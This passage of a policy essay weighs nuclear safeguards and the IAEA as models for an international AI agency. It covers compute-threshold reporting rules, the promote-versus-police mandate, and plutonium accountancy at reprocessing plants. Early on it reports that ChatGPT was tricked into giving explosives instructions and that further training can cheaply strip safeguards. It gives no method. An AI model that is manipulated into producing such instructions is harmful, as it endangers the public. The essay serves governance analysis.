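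### The same model, peaceful and harmful

Klyman and Piliero argue that no narrow capability or "mode" separates peaceful from harmful AI, an objection that would hold even if everyone agreed on the danger. A system that helps chemists design medicines could help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and a tool that writes a company's mass emails can write disinformation just as easily. Kaushik and Korda add that AI ranges from social media algorithms to medical diagnostics, whereas nuclear weapons are useful only for destruction or the threat of it. They also report that one of them tricked ChatGPT, the same model that millions of people were using for homework, into giving instructions for making explosives.

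Part of this contrast comes from comparing a finished bomb with a whole field of technology. Uranium is a closer match for AI, since it has peaceful and military uses and is processed in much the same way for both at first. Nuclear law can handle this overlap because bomb material must eventually reach a composition that an ordinary power reactor does not need, and an inspector can measure it. An AI model undergoes no comparable change. It uses the same weights to answer a medical question and a poisoner's question, and an inspector who examined the file would not find a harmful section to seal off.

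A treaty that forbade "harmful AI" would therefore require inspectors to watch what people do with models, which means reading users' conversations or judging a government's intentions, neither of which safeguards inspectors do. They also couldn't treat the developer's precautions as a sign of peaceful use because, as Klyman and Piliero point out, further training with dangerous data can remove a model's safeguards easily and cheaply. Nuclear inspectors call a similar problem misuse, such as when an operator puts undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor to make plutonium. But misuse of a reactor leaves a physical product, whereas a modified model may look like any other file.

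Some of the worst uses are easier to define than the objection suggests. States could forbid training a model specifically to design biological weapons, just as they forbid the weapons themselves. Such a rule would be worth having, but it would cover very little of the risk, because a general model might acquire the same ability without anyone intending it.

### The first bomb and the slightly better model

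Horowitz and Kahn agree that AI is general-purpose. They add that its strategic value, like that of aircraft carriers, engines or electricity, depends on how good it is and how much of it a country has. Nuclear weapons differ because a state either has one or does not, and even the oldest and crudest weapon changes how other states treat that state.

It makes sense for nuclear inspectors to focus on significant quantities, because the step from no bombs to one is so large. But an AI developer that exceeded a compute limit by 10% might gain a slightly better model, or nothing. An inspection agency could report the excess accurately and still be unable to tell governments whether it mattered.

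States can agree on a limit even when the scale has no obvious breaking point. The recently expired New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, although one more warhead would have made no special difference. Such limits work when each side mainly wants assurance about the other's total. Horowitz and Kahn's argument is therefore a stronger objection to copying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which tries to keep states at zero, than to numerical limits on AI.

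They also allow for an exception. A breakthrough in superintelligence, they write, might give its creator a lasting lead and make AI's value binary after all, though they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven. OpenAI's founders had this sort of system in mind when they proposed their agency. If the founders were right, the agency would be guarding a real boundary, but no one could tell an inspector where it was. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, made this criticism of OpenAI's text in *Can regulation stop artificial intelligence wiping out humanity?* in 2023, noting that there was no settled idea of what superintelligence is or how it might emerge.

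Payne then considered OpenAI's "capability (or resources like compute) threshold". A capability threshold regulates the output, which is hard to do when nobody can specify what to look for. A compute threshold regulates the input, but many other activities also need powerful computers, future laptops will be as powerful as today's supercomputers, and superintelligence might come from a technique that needs less computing power. He concluded that regulators have little chance of regulating something they cannot specify.

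### A rule about conduct

A drafter can avoid much of this by forbidding a kind of conduct. Klyman and Piliero, who have doubts about the nuclear analogy, suggest the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model. It restricts how the two sides' forces behave near each other without limiting the forces themselves. It also requires advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres, and Klyman and Piliero think governments could adapt this requirement to large training runs.

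Suppose a treaty required any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold Belfield uses, to be reported before it began. An inspector would have to establish that the run took place, exceeded the threshold and was not reported in time. It would not matter what the run was for or whether the finished model was peaceful. Governments would need to agree only that runs of this size deserve notice, which is much less than Stewart's consensus on a global danger. The rule also resembles nuclear practice, in which an enrichment plant is a violation only if it is undeclared.

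The rule needs a clear reporting deadline. States once had to give the IAEA preliminary design information 180 days before nuclear material entered a new facility. In 1992 the Board approved a stricter rule that requires states to report as soon as they decide to build or authorise a facility. An AI treaty that required notice only on the first day of training would leave inspectors little time to prepare. Since training runs of this size need a lot of planning, the treaty could instead require a report when a developer commits the chips and money to a run.

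The table compares this rule with other acts that a treaty might forbid.

| Forbidden act | Nearest nuclear equivalent | What inspectors must establish | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run without reporting it | Running an undeclared enrichment plant | The run, its size and the missing report | Dangerous models from smaller runs, and everything done after training |
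| Reporting a run falsely | Undeclared production at a declared plant | The true amount of compute | Dangerous runs that the developer reports truthfully |
| Using a model for a forbidden purpose | Diversion to explosives | What users or governments did with it, and why | Harm that nobody intended |
| Releasing a model that fails an agreed test | None in safeguards | The result, and that the test is sound | Abilities that the test does not reveal |
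| Refusing access to inspectors | Refusing to cooperate with the IAEA | That the state shut them out without good reason | Any danger at sites that are open to inspection |

The reporting rule avoids the objection about peaceful and harmful modes almost entirely. It avoids the consensus objection only in part, because governments still have to choose a figure that corresponds to some level of danger. Physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but no comparable fact makes 10²⁶ FLOP the point at which a model becomes dangerous, and as algorithms improve, developers can reach the same ability with less compute. Belfield intends the threshold to rise so that it covers only the largest models, but an ability that worried governments at the old threshold would be just as worrying if a run below the new one produced it.

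The seriousness of a violation is also hard to judge. A hidden reprocessing plant has few innocent explanations, but a company might hide a training run from its competitors, or miscount. The South Korean and Egyptian cases suggest that a treaty should distinguish late and mistaken reports from deliberate concealment, and let a state explain itself before the agency reaches a finding. A version of paragraph 19 would also let the agency report that it could not verify a state's declarations, without having to prove what the state had trained.

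The largest omission is what happens after a developer files its report. A company could report every run on time and still have each of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, because those occurred during model testing. OpenAI also wanted the authority it proposed to restrict deployment and set security levels, and a reporting rule gives no grounds for either. Governments would have to agree on which test results are unacceptable before the agency could restrict a properly declared model, and Stewart's requirement would then apply in full.

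## Decide whether one agency should both promote and police

A government that opens its plants to inspectors usually wants something in return, and the IAEA can offer help with nuclear technology. Article II of its Statute requires the agency both to promote nuclear technology and to guard against military use of its help, a pairing known as the dual mandate. OpenAI's founders asked only for an agency to police AI, while Belfield's would also promote it.

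The IAEA began by promoting nuclear technology. Elisabeth Röhrlich's *Inspectors for Peace* (2022), a history based on the agency's archives and interviews with diplomats and former staff, calls the early IAEA a "development agency". In a discussion of her argument, Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues (*Roundtable Review 15-24*, 2024) say that developing countries joined for the technology and criticized safeguards as a form of "great power imperialism", while industrialized countries feared that inspectors would spy on their companies. The agency hired its first inspector two years after its founding and carried out its first safeguards inspection in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's review of the book.

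### The Article IV bargain

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes every party's "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as the party keeps its promises about weapons. Parties may also exchange equipment, materials and scientific information, and those able to help others must cooperate in doing so. Historians often call this trade of civil technology for restraint and inspection a grand bargain. Article IV does not set a sum of money or name an agency to spend it, so a state cannot use it to demand a particular reactor.

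The IAEA's main contribution to the bargain is its technical cooperation programme, which supplies equipment, experts, training and fellowships. Governments propose projects, IAEA staff screen them and the Board approves the final list. In 2007 the programme spent over $93 million in 122 countries and territories, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Projects helped countries eradicate tsetse flies and breed higher-yielding crops, and about 1,600 people a year received fellowships to study abroad.

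The IAEA expects to have €129.1 million for the programme in 2026. Members pay for inspections through compulsory dues, but their contributions to technical cooperation are voluntary, with a target of €98 million. In 2024, when the target was €96 million, 111 of the 177 members paid their full share, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing, by the IAEA's count.

Promotion still costs more than verification. The regular budget also includes €127.3 million for nuclear power and science, nuclear techniques for development, and the management of technical cooperation. Adding the technical cooperation programme itself brings the total to about €256 million, 50% more than the verification budget. Developing countries continue to press for their share. In June 2026 their group at the agency, the G77 (2026), asked for more opportunities to take part in and benefit from cooperation on nuclear fusion.

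### The case for separating the roles

India's nuclear test in May 1974 showed how peaceful help can contribute to a nuclear explosive. India had bought a research reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States for its civilian programme. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing few of them, so the reactor could run on natural uranium, some of which turned into plutonium. India separated this plutonium and used it in the device it tested. It had been an IAEA member from the start but refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it described the explosion as peaceful.

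Canada and the United States had supplied India directly, under their own agreements, rather than through the IAEA's assistance programme. Splitting the IAEA in two would therefore not have changed the terms on which Canada sold the reactor. Although the test is strong evidence that promoting a dual-use technology is risky, it is a poor argument against having one agency both promote and inspect.

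Another event of 1974, Congress's abolition of the US Atomic Energy Commission, is more relevant to the design of an agency. The commission had promoted civil nuclear power and regulated its safety for two decades, and critics accused it of going easy on an industry it wanted to see grow. The Energy Reorganization Act moved licensing and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to a separate administration that later became part of the Department of Energy.

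The American split is a stronger warning for OpenAI's proposal than for the IAEA, because OpenAI's authority would issue licenses, as the commission did, whereas safeguards inspectors do not. The IAEA has had similar trouble in its safety work. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, it tried to reassure the public about nuclear power, and critics accused it of a pro-nuclear bias. One of the reviewers in Rentetzi and colleagues recounts that the agency eventually had to make its promotional work less visible to the public.

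The 2009 GAO review of the assistance programme found that four countries the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism (Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria) received $55.7 million from 1997 to 2007, or only about $1.3 million per country per year. Much of the aid was for purposes such as treating disease and improving crops. Three projects in Iran, though, concerned its nuclear power plant at Bushehr, and the US State Department thought that responsible supplier countries would have refused to transfer such technology directly.

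GAO's findings about screening are more serious than the amounts of money involved. American experts reviewed 1,565 proposed projects between 1998 and 2006, but had only the title for 97% of them. They flagged 43 as carrying some proliferation risk, and the IAEA approved 34 of these. The State Department could document its response to the experts' concerns in just one case. The IAEA's Safeguards Department also reviews projects, but the agency restricted GAO's access to those reviews, so GAO could not judge how well they worked.

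The programme was also slow to react to violations. The Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in September 2005, but the agency did not restrict Iranian projects until February 2007, after the UN Security Council passed a resolution. In November 2008, the Board approved a study for a Syrian nuclear power plant while inspectors were still investigating whether Syria had secretly built a reactor. Screening sometimes worked, as in 2006, when the agency refused to help Iran with a heavy-water reactor at Arak, which other members feared could produce plutonium for weapons.

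GAO did not show that any project had helped a weapons programme. The State Department cited this in defence of the IAEA, and GAO replied that nobody could be sure because the IAEA shared so little information. In a 2011 follow-up, GAO stood by its recommendations.

Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, cite two statistical studies of nuclear assistance and weapons programmes. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) linked civil nuclear cooperation to a higher risk that the recipient would start a weapons programme. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found a similar link for IAEA assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle. It is hard to tell from such data how much the aid itself contributed, because governments already interested in weapons may ask for more help.

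### The case for keeping them together

Röhrlich argues that the IAEA kept such a risky mandate because it needs to offer states "tangible benefits" to keep them in the safeguards system. Nearly all the states without nuclear weapons stayed in the agency to take part in civil cooperation, and their membership made nonproliferation more than the project of a superpower "cartel". The State Department gave GAO much the same reason for paying the full US share of the assistance fund, including the part spent in countries under US sanctions. It said the payments kept up international support for the IAEA and its inspections.

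Akira Kurosaki, one of the reviewers in Rentetzi and colleagues, points out that the book does not establish whether the IAEA would have lost its importance if it had limited states' access to nuclear technology. Röhrlich replies that the question is mostly academic, since the Statute contains both tasks, and agrees that she did not measure how well the agency prevented proliferation. Her history is therefore good evidence that benefits helped the agency win members, but much weaker evidence that they prevented proliferation.

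Benefits also did not secure lasting cooperation. From the 1970s, many developing countries voted as a bloc in the agency's governing bodies, resisting stronger safeguards while demanding more technology. An AI agency that recruited members by offering computing power should expect the same, so its founding treaty would need to include strong inspection rights.

The assistance work also helps the IAEA's reputation as a technical body. Röhrlich calls the agency's purely technical character "a myth that everybody knew was a myth", but a useful one, because it gave scientists and diplomats from hostile states cover to work together. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson also admire how the IAEA combines political and technical functions, and want an AI agency to do the same. They cite its independence in 2003, when its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted the US case for war by telling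 the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear weapons programme. The episode shows that an agency with a dual mandate can stand up to its largest donor, but it is weak evidence that one can stand up to an industry. Melina Buns, another of Röhrlich's reviewers, regrets that the nuclear industry is missing from the book.

### What an AI agency could offer

Law and Ho observe that today's hopes and fears about AI echo those about nuclear technology. But the two technologies are supplied very differently. In the 1950s a few governments controlled nuclear materials and know-how, so an agency that could provide them had something rare to offer. AI companies now sell access to their models across much of the world, and some developers give away open-weight models, so an agency that offered governments chatbot subscriptions would add very little.

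Compute is scarcer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 survey that found only 30 countries hosted public cloud data centres with graphics processors, the chips most used for AI. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in 2025, and China had about 15%. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that cheaper access to finished models does not close this gap. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years, but a country that rents a foreign model still cannot train its own and sends its data abroad.

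An agency could therefore offer subsidized computing time, for example to adapt a model to a language that companies neglect. Gomes suggests that subsidized access in monitored cloud environments would keep more users where auditors could see them, although those determined to evade oversight would still go elsewhere. The agency could see how recipients used the machines while it was helping them, an advantage that nuclear aid lacks.

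Such help would be expensive. Belfield reports that the organizer of France's 2025 AI summit called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. The fund alone would be nearly four times the IAEA's technical cooperation budget for 2026. Belfield expects frontier training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars if present trends continue, so even this fund could not bring poor countries to the frontier, though it could pay for smaller models, research and training.

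Skills would be cheaper to provide. RSIS recommends copying the IAEA's capacity-building for nuclear safety, which covers training, staff development and knowledge sharing. An AI agency could train national regulators to test models, advise hospitals on choosing an AI system and help developers protect their weights from theft. Companies have less reason to offer such help impartially, since that might mean advising a customer not to buy.

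If these benefits are to encourage compliance, the agency must also be able to withdraw them. The IAEA has this power on paper. Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, the Board can curtail or suspend assistance when a state fails to correct a violation within a reasonable time. In AI, how well this would work depends on the benefit:

- **Computing time.** The agency or its supplier could cut off a violator's access to a shared data centre within minutes. A state with enough chips of its own would hardly notice.
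- **Models.** A company can close an account, but nobody can recall weights that a user has already downloaded. Closing accounts would also achieve little unless competing companies did the same.
- **Safety help.** The agency could easily withhold this but usually should not, because a developer with poor security is a danger to other countries too. The IAEA helped Belarus to clean up land contaminated by Chernobyl while the country was under US sanctions, and nobody would have been safer if it had refused.

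A treaty could therefore let safety help continue after the Board finds a serious violation but stop computing time automatically, unless the Board votes to continue it. At the IAEA, the Board has to vote to stop assistance. Automatic suspension would avoid delays like the seventeen months in Iran's case, but it might make Board members more reluctant to find a violation.

Like Belfield's chip treaty, these inducements would do little to sway the United States or China, but they could matter a good deal to the other countries that host large data centres. The survey Gomes cites counted 101 cloud regions (clusters of data centres) with graphics processors, 52 of them outside the United States and China. If a developer wanted to avoid inspection at home by renting computers abroad, the agency would need the cooperation of those host governments.

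There is also demand for a bargain of this kind. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) would link AI governance to equitable access. Dzodin's *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (2025) recounts that China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI organization in July 2025 and warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. The Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, suggests the IAEA's mixture of promotion and restraint as one model for that organization. If China's organization offered technology and a separate inspectorate offered only inspections, many governments would probably prefer the Chinese one.

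### Three designs

| Design | For it | Against it | How capture by the industry would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency, with shared staff and money | States get benefits and inspection as a single bargain, and staff learn from both kinds of work | Staff who need a company's help with a project also judge that company | Inspectors go easier on companies that supply the aid programme |
| Two agencies | Inspectors have no projects to protect | States may join only the agency that gives them something | Companies support the promotional agency generously while governments let the inspectorate's budget shrink |
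| One agency, with separate departments and budgets | States still get a single bargain, and inspectors do not depend on the success of projects | The same head and Board oversee both departments | Senior officials delay findings while they negotiate with a company over aid |

The IAEA is closest to the third design. It has separate departments for safeguards and technical cooperation, and it pays for them from different funds. GAO's findings suggest that this separation protects the inspectors better than it protects the aid programme from misuse. IAEA officials told the auditors that the Secretariat could not limit aid even to a country the Board had found in violation, because that decision belonged to the Board.

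Splitting promotion and policing between two agencies would be the cleanest way to avoid a conflict of interest, and governments could deal with the membership problem by giving benefits only to states that accept inspection. But they would have to negotiate and finance two bodies in an already crowded field. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considers managing fragmented rules essential to global cooperation on AI.

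The record of the Global Partnership on AI, which had 29 member states in 2023, suggests that a body that only promotes AI can end up excluding governance from its work. The first Trump administration insisted on terms of reference that directed the group to AI's applications and away from high-level norms or policy. Backovsky and Bryson report that its steering committee then treated AI governance as off limits for expert study. Bryson was one of the group's experts, so this is an insider's complaint, but the written restriction supports it.

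The third design seems the best choice for an agency that only verifies reports of training runs. It keeps the inducement that brought states into the IAEA, and inspectors would have no say over which products reach the market. If governments also gave the agency the power to restrict deployment, as OpenAI proposed, the American experience of 1974 would be a strong argument for a separate regulator. Either way, the treaty should state narrowly what the agency promotes. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* warns against a broad UN agency without a specific mandate. The treaty could name a task such as helping health ministries use AI safely. A mandate for "accelerating AI" would give the agency a stake in the industry's growth.

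AI companies could also influence the agency in a way that the IAEA's assistance programme largely avoids. Belfield expects international rules to concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. An agency that gave out computing time would probably have to buy it from those companies or their partners, or accept it as a gift. During an investigation, a company that had donated a lot of computing time could threaten to withdraw it without putting the threat in writing.

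The agency should therefore buy computing time through open tenders, refuse donations from companies it inspects and publish its contracts. It should also publish the inspectors' reviews of aid projects, with secrets removed, and the reasons for approving any project they flagged. Outsiders could then check how often the agency overruled its inspectors, how many of its staff came from the inspected companies or left to join them, and how long a violator kept receiving computing time.

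## How nuclear material is counted, and how much can go missing unnoticed

Inspectors can detect diversion only if they know how much nuclear material a plant ought to contain. They work this out through material accountancy, which means checking a facility's records against measurements. The agency has added many other tools since the 1990s, but IAEA (2014) still placed accountancy "at the core" of safeguards. Stewart's doubt about safeguarding something intangible is mainly about accountancy, which needs a substance to measure. Accountancy works well at a power reactor but much less well at a large plutonium plant.

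### The balance equation

The IAEA divides nuclear sites into material balance areas so that each account has a clear boundary. In each area, the operator must be able to measure the nuclear material that crosses the boundary and, when necessary, the material inside. A reactor is usually one area, while a big processing plant may have several.

About once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory by measuring or estimating every batch on hand. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that the resulting list gives the type, amount, form and location of the material. Between inventories, the operator records every inventory change. Additions include deliveries and the plutonium that forms in a reactor's fuel. Removals include shipments, measured waste, and material lost to nuclear reactions or radioactive decay. The operator then closes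 the balance:

MUF = (beginning inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there according to the records. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book inventory minus the measured inventory. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, and ships or discards 7,950 kg. Its book inventory is 550 kg. If the operator measures 520 kg, the MUF is 30 kg. A negative MUF means the operator measured more than the books showed.

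A similar gap can appear when material moves between areas. If one plant ships a drum listed as 100 kg and the next plant measures it at 95 kg, the accounts record a shipper/receiver difference of 5 kg.

A state that took plutonium from a declared plant could leave the gap in the accounts and hope that inspectors blamed measurement error. Specialists call this diversion into MUF. The state could also falsify the records so that the books balanced, for example by overstating the plutonium in its waste. Inspectors guard against false records by measuring some of the material themselves. PNNL's *The Evolution of Technical Verification Methods in International Safeguards* (2009), a panel discussion hosted by a US government laboratory, reports that inspectors at some plants wait until the operator has declared its own results before announcing which samples will go to the IAEA's laboratory. The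 operator has to get all its figures right because it doesn't know which ones the inspectors will check.

### How much matters, and how soon

A gap in the accounts is more alarming the larger it is relative to a significant quantity, the IAEA's rough estimate of the material needed for one bomb. The estimate allows for losses in processing and manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

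The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's 2022 Safeguards Glossary. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The detection goals come from Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), because the 2022 glossary describes detection time as a planning estimate and gives no fixed number of months.

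| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or uranium-233; 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides, solutions, unused fuel or scrap | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
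| Uranium enriched below 20%, including natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs for a bomb. If so, the one-month goal for detecting missing separated plutonium is too slow, because a state could make bomb parts from plutonium oxide in one to three weeks. The IAEA may also relax the goals for a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

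The quantities are disputed too. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argues that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too large, though the IAEA has kept them. If Cochran is right, inspectors should worry about a single kilogram of plutonium, and every shortcoming described below is eight times worse.

### Counting items and measuring bulk material

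At most reactors, the nuclear material is in sealed fuel assemblies, bundles of metal rods that crane operators move as single objects. Inspectors can count the assemblies, check their serial numbers and test some of them for radiation. Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero at these "item facilities". Any other figure means someone has made a mistake or an assembly is missing.

An operator might still swap an assembly for a dummy, so inspectors have to decide how many to test. Suppose a store holds 100 spent fuel assemblies and two are dummies. According to Lyman, two assemblies from a pressurized-water reactor, a common type of power reactor, contain about one significant quantity of plutonium. An inspector who tests 30 at random, with an instrument that always recognizes a dummy, has a 51% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, the inspector has to test 78. This is tedious,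 but testing more assemblies improves the chance of detection, and an inspector who tests all 100 will find both dummies.

Enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and factories that make reactor fuel are bulk facilities, where the material is a powder, gas or solution and can't be counted as separate items. *Unsafeguardable Enriching Uranium and Reprocessing Spent Fuel* calls them the "most stressing" places for the IAEA to safeguard. Material unaccounted for (MUF) at a bulk facility is almost never zero, even when the operator is honest, because every measurement is slightly wrong and some material always sticks to the equipment.

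Chemists can measure the plutonium in a dissolved sample to within about 0.1%, even in highly radioactive solutions, according to the specialists on the PNNL panel. They add a known amount of plutonium with a different mix of isotopes, then measure the resulting mix. The closer it is to the mix they added, the less plutonium the sample contained. For closed containers, inspectors can count the neutrons that plutonium emits in small bursts. A count takes 10 to 15 minutes and is accurate to 1 or 2% if the material is dry, and more elaborate counters do better than 1%. For plutonium stuck inside the equipment, the panel put the accuracy at only about 10%.

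A plant's overall accuracy depends on all of these measurements. When an operator closes a balance, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.2% at an enrichment plant, 0.5% at a plutonium fuel factory and 1% for plutonium at a reprocessing plant. It expects 4% at a separate scrap store and 25% at a separate waste store.

The problem is worst at only a small number of plants. In *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (2014), Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman counted about 25 civilian plants worldwide that enriched uranium, reprocessed spent fuel or made fuel containing plutonium, and several of these were in nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA inspects far more sites of other kinds. The calculation that follows is therefore a fair criticism of safeguards at the largest plutonium plants, but would be misleading as a description of safeguards in general.

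### An 800-tonne reprocessing plant

In 1990 Marvin Miller, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated how much plutonium could go missing from a plant like the one Japan was planning at Rokkasho, which was to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The calculation is easy to repeat with round numbers:

1. Spent fuel is about 1% plutonium, so the plant handles 8 tonnes, or 8,000 kg, of plutonium a year.
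2. An uncertainty of 1% is 80 kg. This is a standard deviation, so even if nothing is missing, the MUF will be more than 80 kg above or below zero in about one year out of three.
3. Inspectors want false alarms in no more than 5% of years. They must therefore ignore any MUF below 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg.
4. If the plant really loses 132 kg, measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it, so the alarm goes off only half the time. To be 95% sure of an alarm, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger.
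5. Together, the two margins come to 3.29 standard deviations, or 263 kg. Rounding the multiplier to 3.3 gives 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities.

The same assumptions give the chance of an alarm for smaller losses:

| Plutonium lost over the year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
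| 264 kg | 33 | 95% |

An operator who took enough plutonium for one bomb would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%, so the annual accounts alone are almost useless for detecting a theft of that size.

Lyman reports that Miller's answer was 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. Miller used the same multiplier and 1% uncertainty, so he must have assumed that the plant handled about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium instead of 8. Fuel with 0.8% plutonium would lower the figure to about 211 kg, or 26 significant quantities, so the composition of the fuel makes little difference to the conclusion.

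The 246 kg is the real loss at which an alarm becomes 95% likely. A measured shortfall of half that amount would already set off the alarm. Readers can easily misunderstand the figure because Lyman writes that a diversion would have to exceed it before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that a diversion had occurred. An alarm would not prove diversion, since it could also come from a leak or a faulty instrument.

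The 1% figure is more doubtful than the other constants. The IAEA set such values in the 1970s, from operating experience, as a standard that plants could achieve under normal conditions, so its continued use of the 1% figure in 2022 is weak evidence of how well a modern plant performs. Kuperman and colleagues nevertheless infer from the unchanged figure that measurement in the chemical process area had made no apparent progress since 1990.

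Better measurement would help, but not enough. To detect a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence, the plant would need an overall uncertainty of 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plutonium it handles in a year. That is about a third of the uncertainty in the best laboratory analysis of a single sample, and the plant would have to achieve it across all its tanks, pipes and waste drums.

Lyman also suggests accepting more false alarms, as people have at airports since the attacks of September 2001. But even if inspectors accepted a false alarm in one year out of five, the loss they could detect with 95% probability would only fall from 263 kg to 199 kg, which is still about 25 significant quantities. Kuperman and colleagues warn that false alarms interrupt production, and that operators who get too many may ignore the alarms or switch them off.

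The IAEA knew about the problem. Its outside advisers had recommended that safeguards have a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity, with false alarms below 5%. When the agency could not achieve this at large plants, it adopted a looser "accountancy verification goal" based on what measurements could detect. It dropped that goal from its revised criteria in 1991. Lyman notes that some saw this as an attempt to raise standards, but thinks it could also have been a way to hide embarrassing results. Other specialists were more optimistic at the time. The American Physical Society (1990) published J. E. Lovett's article "International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective".

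### What large plants have lost track of

Several plants have had discrepancies of more than one significant quantity. Lyman describes the following cases, none of which he presents as a proven theft or diversion.

At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, powder began to stick to the equipment soon after the plant opened in 1988. By 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. The operator had an instrument for measuring the stuck plutonium, but its uncertainty was about 15%, or roughly 10 kg. All 69 kg was probably still inside the equipment, but with that uncertainty the IAEA could not rule out that someone had taken enough for a bomb. It asked the operator to cut open the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. The operator agreed only after an American campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million removing,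 cleaning and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

The reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger gap. In January 2003 Japan admitted that since 1977 the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the incoming fuel was estimated to contain. Months later, it said that 106 kg had gone into liquid waste and 12 kg into discarded metal fuel casings, and that 29 kg had decayed into americium. That left 59 kg unexplained, or about seven significant quantities. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these figures so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

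At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leading to a measuring tank leaked for months in 2004 and 2005. About 190 kg of plutonium, in 83 cubic metres of solution, collected inside the plant. In March 2005, eight months after the leak began, accountants noticed an unusual difference between the amounts recorded as shipped and received. Confirming the cause took another month. Accounting worked better than the plant's safety instruments, several of which were faulty. But the goal for separated plutonium was to detect a loss within a month, and the operator had said its near-continuous accounting system was fully operational.

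In these cases, inspectors and operators took a long time to explain the discrepancies. A balance shows that material is missing from the accounts, but finding out why often depends on whether the operator will stop production and take equipment apart. An agency with a one-month detection goal may have to decide whether to accuse a government long before it knows the reason.

### More frequent balances

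Much of the difficulty comes from closing the balance only once a year. If the 800-tonne plant closed it every week, it would handle about 154 kg of plutonium per balance. An uncertainty of 1% would then be 1.5 kg, and inspectors could detect a loss of about 5 kg. Fifty-two tests a year would produce two or three false alarms, so inspectors would need a stricter alarm level, which would raise the detectable loss to a little over 7 kg. This agrees with Miller's finding that weekly balances could reveal the sudden loss of one significant quantity.

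The plant cannot stop every week for a full inventory, because emptying the equipment, measuring everything and resolving errors takes about a week. Operators therefore use near-real-time accountancy, measuring or estimating the material in tanks and pipes while the plant runs, which adds further error. If the plant had 600 kg in process and operators knew this amount to within 1%, the error would be 6 kg, about four times the error from the week's throughput.

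Slow theft is also much harder to catch. An operator who took 8 kg over a year would remove about 150 g a week, a tenth of the weekly uncertainty. If the weekly errors were independent, they would partly cancel when added up, leaving an uncertainty of about 11 kg for the year. But an instrument that always reads 1% low makes the same error every week, and after a year the total error would again be 80 kg. Frequent balances are therefore a good defence against sudden theft, but they work against gradual theft only as well as the operator and inspectors can find and correct persistent errors.

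### Seals, cameras and design checks

Inspectors also use containment and surveillance, chiefly seals and cameras, which Nuclear Engineering International describes as an important complement to accountancy. Once inspectors have measured and sealed a container, they need not measure it again if the seal is intact. A reactor core can stay sealed until the operator next opens it for refuelling. At reprocessing plants, cameras monitor the spent fuel pools and the route by which the fuel enters the plant, and seals on tanks reveal unauthorized withdrawals.

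A seal can show that someone opened a tank, but not how much material they took, so inspectors have to measure the material again whenever a seal breaks or a camera fails. Kuperman and colleagues point out that many parts of a reprocessing plant have too many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks for seals and cameras to cover. The IAEA Bulletin (1990) warned that automation could make nuclear material less accessible for verification.

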